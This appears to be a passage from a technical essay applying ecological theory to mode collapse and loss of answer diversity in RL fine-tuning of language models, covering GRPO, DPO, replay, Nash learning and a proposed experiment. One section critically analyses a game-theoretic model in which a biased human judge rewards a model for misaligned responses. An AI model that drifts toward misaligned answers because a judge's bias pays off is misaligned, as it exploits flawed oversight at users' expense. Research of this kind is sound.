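A seed bank is the stock of dormant seeds in the soil, which lets a plant return after a year when none of its seedlings survived. Replay likewise lets a mode return after the policy has stopped sampling it. But plants add many seeds in good years and use them up through germination, so the stock reflects past success, whereas Re:Max permanently keeps one example of each mode and rehearses it on a fixed schedule.

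D'Aliberti and colleagues also tried a version closer to a real seed bank, weighting each stored mode by how often the policy had found it. This preserved less diversity than weighting all modes equally. On the smallest model, equal weighting gave 0.32 more distinct correct solutions per problem in eight responses, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

Seed banks help species coexist through the storage effect, which has three conditions. Replay satisfies only the last, and only loosely.

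| Condition | Desert plants | Re:Max |
|---|---|---|
| Species respond differently to the environment | One germinates in wet years, another in dry years | Absent: every correct mode always earns the same reward |
| Competition is stronger in good times | A common species' seedlings crowd one another in its good years | Absent: modes have no good or bad times |
| Something limits losses in bad times | Dormant seeds survive | Present: rehearsal keeps a stored mode from vanishing |

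Even the last match is imperfect. In the storage effect, dormancy protects a species from competition mainly in bad years. Replay gives a stored mode the same help at all times, which is closer to a steady arrival of seeds from elsewhere. With natural-gradient steps, the replay term becomes

dp_i/dt = λ(1/k − p_i)

for every stored mode. This is the immigration term that the forward KL penalty produces, with equal shares in place of the reference shares. Ordinary gradient steps weaken it, so that a very rare mode grows at a constant percentage rate instead of receiving a constant inflow.

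Immigration can maintain a species without environmental variation, which explains how replay can work under a fixed reward. It can also maintain a poorly adapted species. Similarly, if developers changed what counts as correct, Re:Max would keep replaying outdated solutions unless they rechecked the buffers.

After training, the team tested how well diverse answers survive a change in the task. They withdrew one option, such as a colour in graph colouring, and checked whether any of four earlier correct answers remained valid. At least one did more often with Re:Dr than with Dr.GRPO, by 20 percentage points in graph colouring but only 0.1 in equation solving. Diverse answers can therefore be useful when the task changes. Because the task changed only after training, the experiment does not test whether changing it during training would preserve diversity.

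### Changing the reward during training

Suppose that training rewards concise answers in some rounds and detailed answers in others. For these two modes, the replicator equation gives

d ln(p_1/p_2) / dt = r_1(t) − r_2(t).

Over many rounds, the log odds change by the average reward gap multiplied by time. Alternating the rewards therefore has the same long-run result as training on their average. If the reward for detail applies 60% of the time and both rewards create equally large gaps, detailed answers displace concise ones.

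Alternation supplies the two conditions that replay lacks. The modes do well at different times, and a common mode faces more competition in its good times because its high reward raises the policy's average reward. But alternation doesn't provide buffering, since a rare mode loses as much in a bad round, on a logarithmic scale, as it gains in a good one. Ordinary gradient steps slow a rare mode's losses, but they slow its gains just as much. A KL penalty keeps both modes at some positive share, but it would also do so under a constant reward.

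Old training examples could provide real buffering. Imagine a large dataset from which developers retrain the model each round. They replace a fraction δ of the examples with fresh responses, selected in proportion to exp(r) under the current reward, and leave the rest alone. The retained examples don't compete again, like mature trees that live on while seedlings contest the gaps. With perfect retraining, a mode's new share is

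p_i′ = (1 − δ)p_i + δ · p_i exp(r_i)/Z,

where Z is the policy's current average of exp(r).

The next table applies this to two modes. The reward favours the minority's mode by a gap of 2 in 40% of rounds and the other mode by the same gap in the remaining 60%. Each invasion growth rate is the average change per round in the logarithm of a mode's share.

| Examples replaced per round | Minority's mode when rare | Majority's mode when rare |
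|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| 90% | −0.14 | +0.54 |
| 50% | +0.23 | +0.63 |
| 10% | +0.14 | +0.26 |

If developers replace half the dataset or less, both modes can recover from rarity. This is a true storage effect, since all three conditions hold. No published experiment appears to have tested it as a way to preserve modes. It may also offer little new in practice, because when δ is very small, a mode can recover under exactly the same condition as in polarized curation, which uses both rewards in every round. Long runs of one reward also add a risk. With 10% replacement, fifty unfavorable rounds in a row would reduce a rare mode to about 1% of its earlier share, which might be too little to sample.

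### Changing prompts and the remaining mechanisms

Developers could also vary the mix of prompts. An approach that is useful only for geometry problems becomes dormant while training includes no geometry, because no update acts directly on those prompts. This protects the approach only partly, since all prompts share the same parameters. Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR updates on some problems made correct solutions to others less likely. Even with complete protection, varying the mix would preserve different approaches to different prompts but would not keep two approaches to the same prompt.

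Fitness-density covariance has a direct counterpart across prompts, where each prompt is a place and a mode's share on that prompt is its local abundance. Suppose a style has a 1% share on every prompt and earns 0.3 more reward than the established style on half of them and 0.3 less on the other half. Its overall growth rate starts near zero. By time 5, its share is 4.3% on the favourable prompts and 0.2% on the others, so 95% of its probability is on the favourable prompts and its overall growth rate is about +0.26. As with separate niches, the policy has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Researchers could calculate this covariance from training records, but no measurement seems to have been published.

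Relative nonlinearity has no obvious counterpart, because the growth rates of all modes respond to the average reward r̄ along curves of the same shape. In the replicator equation, a rise in r̄ lowers every mode's growth rate by the same amount, so fluctuations in r̄ favour none of them. PPO and GRPO usually clip large changes in a token's probability, which bends these curves, but they apply the same limit to every mode. Relative nonlinearity would also require each mode, when common, to make the reward fluctuate in a way that favours its rival, and there is no evidence that this happens.

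### When every answer loses to another

All the mechanisms so far assume that each answer has its own reward. A group's preferences can be impossible to describe that way, even if each member is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a classic example in which one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

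In a Condorcet cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. No set of rewards can match all three preferences. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, rewards can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle.

Suppose that training instead scores each answer by its chance of beating a response drawn from the current policy. Let each winning answer in the cycle win with probability ½ + a, so a is 1/6 in the example. The policy's average score is always ½, and the replicator equation becomes

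d ln p_A / dt = a(p_B − p_C)

d ln p_B / dt = a(p_C − p_A)

d ln p_C / dt = a(p_A − p_B).

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the product p_A · p_B · p_C never changes. No answer can disappear, because the product would then be zero. The shares keep changing unless they start at one third each. Starting from 80% for A and 10% each for B and C, every answer's share rises and falls between 3.4% and 80%. When A is common, C gains because it beats A. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C, and A then gains because it beats B.

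All three answers persist together, although no two of them could coexist without the third. If a developer stopped training at an arbitrary moment, one answer might still have most of the probability.

Because real updates have a finite size, each one slightly reduces the product, and the swings grow until one answer becomes too rare to sample. If A is lost, B beats C and becomes the only answer left. A KL penalty with equal reference shares instead shrinks the swings and brings the policy to an even mixture.

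### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this kind of scoring into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

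the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

Their example shows how this can preserve diversity. Three types of people each care about only one comparison. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Suppose the first type makes up 31.3% of people and the others 34.3% each. Answer 1 then has a slightly higher fitted reward than the other answers, so maximizing reward without a KL penalty produces answer 1 every time. The Nash policy gives 34.3% each to answers 1 and 2 and 31.3% to answer 3. If the first type became slightly more common than the others, reward maximization would switch entirely to answer 2, while the Nash policy would barely change.

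In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, which gives the game a single equilibrium. To reach it, their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy:

log π_new(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_mix) + constant.

The first two terms on the right move the policy a little toward the reference policy, and together they define the opponent, π_mix. The third term raises the probability of responses that tend to beat this opponent. Standard methods that play against the current policy may circle the equilibrium, so that only the average of all past policies converges. Storing many versions of a language model takes a lot of space, but Nash-MD doesn't require it because its latest policy converges by itself. After T updates, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1,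 the divergence is at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately.

The penalty also keeps rare answers from vanishing. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), which extends the approach to whole conversations, proves that the equilibrium gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce. As with ordinary RLHF, that probability may be too small to notice.

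Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarization, using another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that the two methods used different learned models, which makes a fair comparison difficult. The main results are win rates, so they do not show whether Nash learning preserved more kinds of summary.

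### An answer that beats every other

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the KL penalty in Nash learning approaches zero and if there are no ties, the Nash policy gives a single response exactly when a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise it gives several. A preference cycle among the other responses doesn't change this. In one of their examples, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. But answer 4 beats answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51% respectively, so the policy gives only answer 4.

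The replicator equation gives the same outcome. Answer 4 always has a better than even chance of beating a response sampled from the policy, so its share grows until nothing else is left. Once Answer 4 is established, the other three have invasion growth rates of −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001 and equal reference shares, the strongest of the three keeps about 0.005% of the probability.

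Nash learning therefore does little to preserve the answer an ordinary minority prefers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the unpenalized Nash policy always gives A. With a penalty of β = 0.1, B's share is 27%, compared with 1.7% under RLHF at the same β. The shares differ because a 60–40 split is a gap of 0.1 in the chance of winning but 0.41 in fitted reward. At β = 0.01, B's share falls to 0.005% under Nash learning too. In the earlier example with four answers, the compromise C had the highest fitted reward, but Nash learning without a penalty would always give A, which 60% of people prefer to each alternative.

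Belonging to a cycle does not guarantee survival either. Liu and colleagues describe a cycle of four answers in which the Nash policy assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers and zero to the fourth. The fourth beats one of those three two times in three but loses to each of the other two just as often, so it wins only 44% of the time against the mixture.

How much diversity Nash learning preserves thus depends on how often an overall winner exists. Liu and colleagues argue that winners are rare when there are many responses. They assume that each rater's ranking is a random draw in which response i tends to rank higher the larger its weight λ_i. If the number of raters is fixed and the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of an overall winner approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. With three raters, it falls roughly as 1/√n.

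This result depends on having few raters. In the same model, a randomly chosen person prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the weights differ and enough people vote, the majority on each pair favours the response with the larger weight. The cycles then disappear, and the response with the largest weight beats all the others. Nash learning would converge on that single response if its preference model accurately represented such a population.

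Stable cycles require groups with different rankings, as in the three-way example. There is little evidence of how common such cycles are among raters of language models. Cycles were rare in the preferences that Chen and colleagues simulated from HelpSteer, and some of those cycles may be artificial.

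## What the ecological account predicts and where it fails

Under a KL penalty, the target distribution, p_i ∝ u_i exp(r_i/β), already gives the final shares, and GX-Chen and colleagues use it to explain mode collapse without any ecology. If training reaches that target, the ecological account gives the same shares and adds nothing. It can add something when training stops early, when many policies are equally good endpoints, or when sampling keeps training from reaching its target. The predictions, the proposed experiment and any calculations without a named source are inferences.

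### What the target distribution leaves out

Suppose two correct answers have equal rewards and equal reference shares, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1. The target gives each answer half the probability, however rare one of them has become. With ordinary gradient steps and one score per answer, an answer that has fallen to 1% takes about 130 units of time to return to 10%. An answer at 0.01% takes about 6,200, so training may well end before it recovers. Without a KL penalty, RLVR has no single target, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

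Two methods can also have the same target and behave differently. Ahmadi and colleagues compare their method with DMPO, which also trains a diffusion language model toward a reference policy reweighted by reward. Both methods need the constant that makes the target's probabilities sum to one. DMPO estimates it from the current samples, so once those samples concentrate on a few answers, answers outside them receive no training signal. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that this restarts the concentration, so they train a small network to predict the constant instead. They had no DMPO checkpoint to test, so their argument about DMPO is only theoretical.

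The equations of gradient ascent already contain the ecological account, since an invasion growth rate is just the rate of change of a mode's log share when that share is near zero. Ecology contributes the choice of what to measure. The final diversity of a training run doesn't show whether training was protecting the rare modes or had not finished removing them. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by making a mode rare and checking whether its share grows with further training.

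### The RLHF game

An earlier two-page abstract, *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025), applied the replicator equation to RLHF. In it, two models compete for a human judge's approval, and each gives either an aligned or a misaligned response. If only one model gives an aligned response, it receives 1 − ε and the other receives ε, where ε is the judge's error rate. If both responses are aligned, the first model receives a and the second 1 − a. If both are misaligned, the first receives c and the second 1 − c.

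With a roughly neutral judge, both models become aligned. Mattsson concludes that if the judge strongly favours the second model, so that a and c are both below ε, the first model becomes misaligned and the second aligned. But that outcome is not stable with these payoffs. If ε = 0.05 and a = c = 0.02, for example, the favoured model earns 0.95 by being aligned while its rival is misaligned, but would earn 0.98 by becoming misaligned too. Its rival would then do better by becoming aligned, and so on. The replicator equation produces endless cycles around a mixture in which the first model is 97% misaligned and the second 97% aligned. Mattsson's outcome is stable if the judge's strong bias applies only when both responses are aligned (a below ε, c above it).

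The game shows that a judge's bias toward one model can reward misalignment even when the judge usually recognizes the better response. It has only two strategies and no training runs, so it can't show how many acceptable answers survive. In ordinary RLHF, both responses often come from the same model, so the bias averages out. The log odds of aligned responses then grow at the constant rate ½ − ε, which is competitive exclusion.

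### Four predictions

The ecological account makes four predictions that training runs could test:

- Among equally rewarded modes, the one with an early lead usually wins, and larger groups make upsets rarer.
- A mode that has become rare recovers only if its invasion growth rate is positive.
- Stronger stabilization lets a mode survive a larger reward deficit.
- Methods that train on fixed pairs, such as DPO, do not amplify an early lead through sampling.

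**Early leads and group size.** In a simplified model with one score per mode, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that group size K changes only the length of Dr.GRPO's average update, by a factor of (K − 1)/K, and not its direction. Lochab and colleagues' drift formula grows in proportion to K, but only because it sums the responses' contributions instead of averaging them. Larger groups should therefore mainly reduce noise. For example, if the leading answer makes up 60% of correct responses and its only rival 40%, the rival outnumbers it in 17% of samples of eight correct responses but only about 4% of samples of 64.

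*Predictable GRPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rewards. Across three models, the average reward followed nearly the same curve at both group sizes tested, and group size mainly set the noise level. The best evidence about modes is still the simulation by Lochab and colleagues in which the initial leader won all ten runs. When D'Aliberti and colleagues increased the group size from 16 to 24 on ModeBench, average pairwise diversity rose only from 0.004 to 0.008, but they did not measure which mode won. No published language-model experiment appears to have varied group size and recorded the winning mode.

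**Recovery from rarity.** Over a short enough period, this prediction is true by definition. Two further claims could be wrong, that the growth rate can be calculated from the training method and that its sign predicts what happens later. The closest test comes from Hwang and Hwang, who added a bonus for rare answers to TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority. An answer that appears N times in a group of G gets a bonus of −c ln(N/G), where c sets the strength.

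Near collapse, a typical informative group contains G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leader earns 1 for being the majority, and the rare answer's bonus exceeds the leader's by c ln(G − 1). The rare answer therefore gains only if

c > 1 / ln(G − 1),

which is 0.514 for groups of eight. This is an invasion condition, although Hwang and Hwang don't use the term. If the algorithm divides the majority reward by its standard deviation but leaves the bonus alone, the threshold near collapse rises to 1.554.

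They tested this on the mathematics problems described earlier. Without a bonus, most of the problems they counted collapsed onto one answer. With a bonus of c = 0.6 added before the division, at most 2% did in any of the six runs, but the same bonus added after the division did not prevent collapse. Further runs placed the threshold for preventing collapse between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus was added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it was added after, as predicted. The bonus raised the chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts from 56% to 71%, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 48% to 37%.

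Those runs all began with a policy that had not collapsed. In a separate test with single-letter answers, some models started from a collapsed state. When the bonus was added after the division, these models stayed collapsed at strengths that protected an uncollapsed model, and recovered only at higher strengths. The invasion condition predicts this pattern, but the reward in this test was agreement with the model's own majority. Nobody seems to have made one acceptable answer rare in a model trained on human preferences and then resumed training.

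**Stabilization against a reward gap.** The same calculation applies when the established answer has a reward advantage Δ. The rare answer gains share if c ln(G − 1) > Δ, so with groups of eight, c = 0.3 overcomes a deficit of up to about 0.58, and c = 0.6 one of up to about 1.17. Under a KL penalty, no finite deficit makes the invasion growth rate negative, so the comparable test is how large the deficit can be while the rare answer keeps a useful share, such as 1%. Hwang and Hwang varied the strength of the bonus but not the reward gap. A proper test would vary both, but no such runs appear to exist.

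The coefficient in the code can also differ from the actual strength of the diversity term. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses diversity rewards that depend on how responses in a group compare with one another. When the reward is based on pairs of responses, GRPO retains a third of the diversity term in the true gradient with groups of four, three sevenths with groups of eight, and none with groups of two. Two responses differ from each other by the same amount, so they earn equal diversity rewards and neither has an advantage. Developers can correct some of these rewards by multiplying the coefficient by 3 for groups of four or 7/3 for groups of eight, but no coefficient corrects a reward that weights diversity by quality.

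**Training without fresh samples.** Suppose a fixed dataset contains many comparisons of two modes, raters split evenly between them, and their reference shares are equal. With one score per mode, DPO changes the log odds of mode 1 at the rate

2β[½ − σ(β ln(p_1/p_2))].

At β = 0.1, the pull is +0.023 when mode 1 has a 1% share and +0.043 when it has a 0.01% share. The pull grows as the mode becomes rarer because the mode still appears in the dataset just as often. With ordinary gradient steps on fresh samples and the same KL penalty, the pull shrinks from 0.009 to 0.0002. The units of time differ between the methods, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

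In simulations by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell further when more of the compared responses came from the current policy, which fits this prediction. Direct evidence would require training one language model on fixed pairs and another on fresh ones, with the same raters, and tracking individual modes. No such comparison appears to be available. DPO can still reduce diversity in other ways, as it did in the Olmo models, because unequal preferences and likelihood displacement don't depend on fresh samples.

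### An invasion experiment

Researchers could test the predictions with existing tools, starting with PantryPlan, the meal-planning task in ModeBench. Each answer is six binary digits that show which ingredients to use, so there are only 64 possible answers. Researchers can therefore calculate the model's probability for each one directly, without sampling error. Estimating a 1% share from samples would take about 4,000 responses per problem to get a relative error of roughly 16%.

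1. Choose about 32 problems on which the starting model gives several correct answers. In ModeBench's usual setup, with 384 problems and one per update, each problem gets only eight direct updates in a full run. With 32 problems, each would get 96.
2. For each problem, pick one correct answer as the invader. Fine-tune a copy of the model on correct answers in which the invader makes up 1%, and check that its share has fallen to about that level.
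3. Resume training with the method under test, using the original model as the reference policy. If the altered model became the reference, the KL penalty would help to keep the invader rare.
4. Measure the invader's growth rate, [ln p(T) − ln p(0)]/T, over the first T updates, while its share is still small. Record its log odds against the established answers as well, because a general rise in accuracy can increase every correct answer's share.
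5. Continue training to see whether the early growth rate predicts the final share.
6. Repeat with each correct answer as the invader, several random seeds, different group sizes and a starting share of 0.1%. To test tolerance of a reward gap, subtract a fixed amount from the invader's reward.
7. Run everything again with the chosen problems left out of training. Any change in the invader's share must then come from updates on other problems.

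The table gives the predictions for equal rewards, assuming one score per answer, ordinary gradient steps and roughly equal reference shares.

| Method | Invader's log odds against an established correct answer |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | Fall while errors remain |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | Fall while errors are common, then slowly rise |
| Inverse probability scaling | Rise from the start, if the groups contain the invader |
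| Re:Max with the invader in its buffer | Rise once errors are rare enough for the strength of replay |
| DPO on fixed pairs with evenly split labels | Rise toward the reference odds |

Several results would count against the ecological account. The most damaging would be invaders that grow when rare but regularly disappear later, or that shrink at first and then recover without any change in training. The account would also be wrong about sampling if DPO amplified early leads as much on fixed, evenly split pairs as it does on fresh pairs. If stronger bonuses did not allow larger reward deficits, the concept of stabilization would have no practical use. If the invader changed just as much when its own problem was left out of training, competition within a prompt would be the wrong thing to model.

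For human preferences, the experiment would need prompts that can be answered in a few recognizable styles and raters who consistently split over those styles in the same proportions. A classifier would have to identify the styles, so the measurements would be noisier. Researchers could start with simulated raters, split 60 to 40, and then replace them with people.

### Shared parameters

The final step of that list addresses the most serious weakness of the analogy, which is that prompts share all of a model's parameters, whereas species in separate lakes do not compete. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies the effect of this sharing when the reward is agreement with the majority. In its model, each of N problems has two possible answers and its own parameter. One additional parameter, with strength λ, pushes every problem toward the same answer.

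With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from every problem. Adding problems therefore makes each one take longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the shared parameter's influence more time to grow. In simulations, the model begins to collapse onto the same answer for every problem at about 2.6/(λ²G) problems, where G is larger when the model is less certain at the start. If λ is 0.1 and half the problems initially favour each answer, this threshold is about 500 problems when the initial preferences are 62 to 38, and about 10,000 when they are 75 to 25. In earlier experiments that Ding cites, training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more.

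In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A theory that treats each prompt as its own community would miss this effect. Ding's theory ranked the transformer runs by risk, but it predicted their outcomes no better than a rule that always forecasts collapse, partly because the links between problems changed during training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* also cites parameter sharing as the reason different prompts collapse onto one answer. Hwang and Hwang saw collapsed questions switch from one leading letter to another, which is ruled out by their theory that treats each question separately.

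Extending the ecological model to include the effect of every prompt on every other would require measuring those effects, which change as the language model learns. Without them, the account is most credible for short periods and for training on few prompts, and its forecasts for a full training run are much less reliable.

### Other limits of the analogy

What counts as a mode depends on how researchers group responses. D'Aliberti and colleagues repeated part of their Python analysis with a coarser grouping that treats a divisor and its partner, such as 3 and 6 for the number 18, as the same choice. The gain from replay fell from 0.43 extra solutions in eight responses to 0.08 on one difficulty level, and from 0.42 to zero on a harder one. A broad mode can also grow while one of its parts disappears. This is a moderate problem, which researchers can manage by choosing a grouping in advance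 and repeating the analysis with a different one.

The constraint that probabilities sum to one is a less serious problem for the ecological account. Species can all increase at once in an empty habitat, but one mode can gain probability only if another loses it. The pond bacteria experiment therefore has no direct equivalent. It compared each species' growth with and without competitors, but a mode without competitors already has a share of 100% and cannot grow. This leaves no obvious way to measure niche overlap in a policy. Invasion growth rates are still usable because they need only relative changes.

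Unlike extinct species, lost modes can also return. Training on one prompt may teach a language model to produce an answer it had stopped giving on another. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tested models on AMC23, a set of competition problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 88% before training, 77% after Dr.GRPO and 85% with replay added, although the replay buffers held no solutions to those problems. "Extinction" is therefore too strong a word for a mode that no longer appears in samples. The difference hardly matters to users unless later training or the prompt brings the mode back.

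### From checked answers to human preferences

Nearly all the training runs that bear on the predictions base their reward on checked answers or majority agreement. The sampling feedback should carry over to PPO or GRPO with a learned reward, because the factor p_i in the update doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Its importance may differ, though, because a reward model rarely gives two modes exactly the same score. The higher-scoring mode can eventually overtake one with an early lead, if it is still common enough to be sampled.

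Learned rewards may also allow random drift to continue for longer. An all-correct group of responses gives no signal under RLVR, but a reward model would score the responses slightly differently, and GRPO's normalization would turn those small differences into full-sized advantages. If the differences were mostly noise, the shares could keep drifting even after every response was good. Concentration may therefore be greater than RLVR results suggest, but this needs testing. The direction of the predictions is thus more likely to transfer to human preferences than any threshold or rate measured under RLVR.
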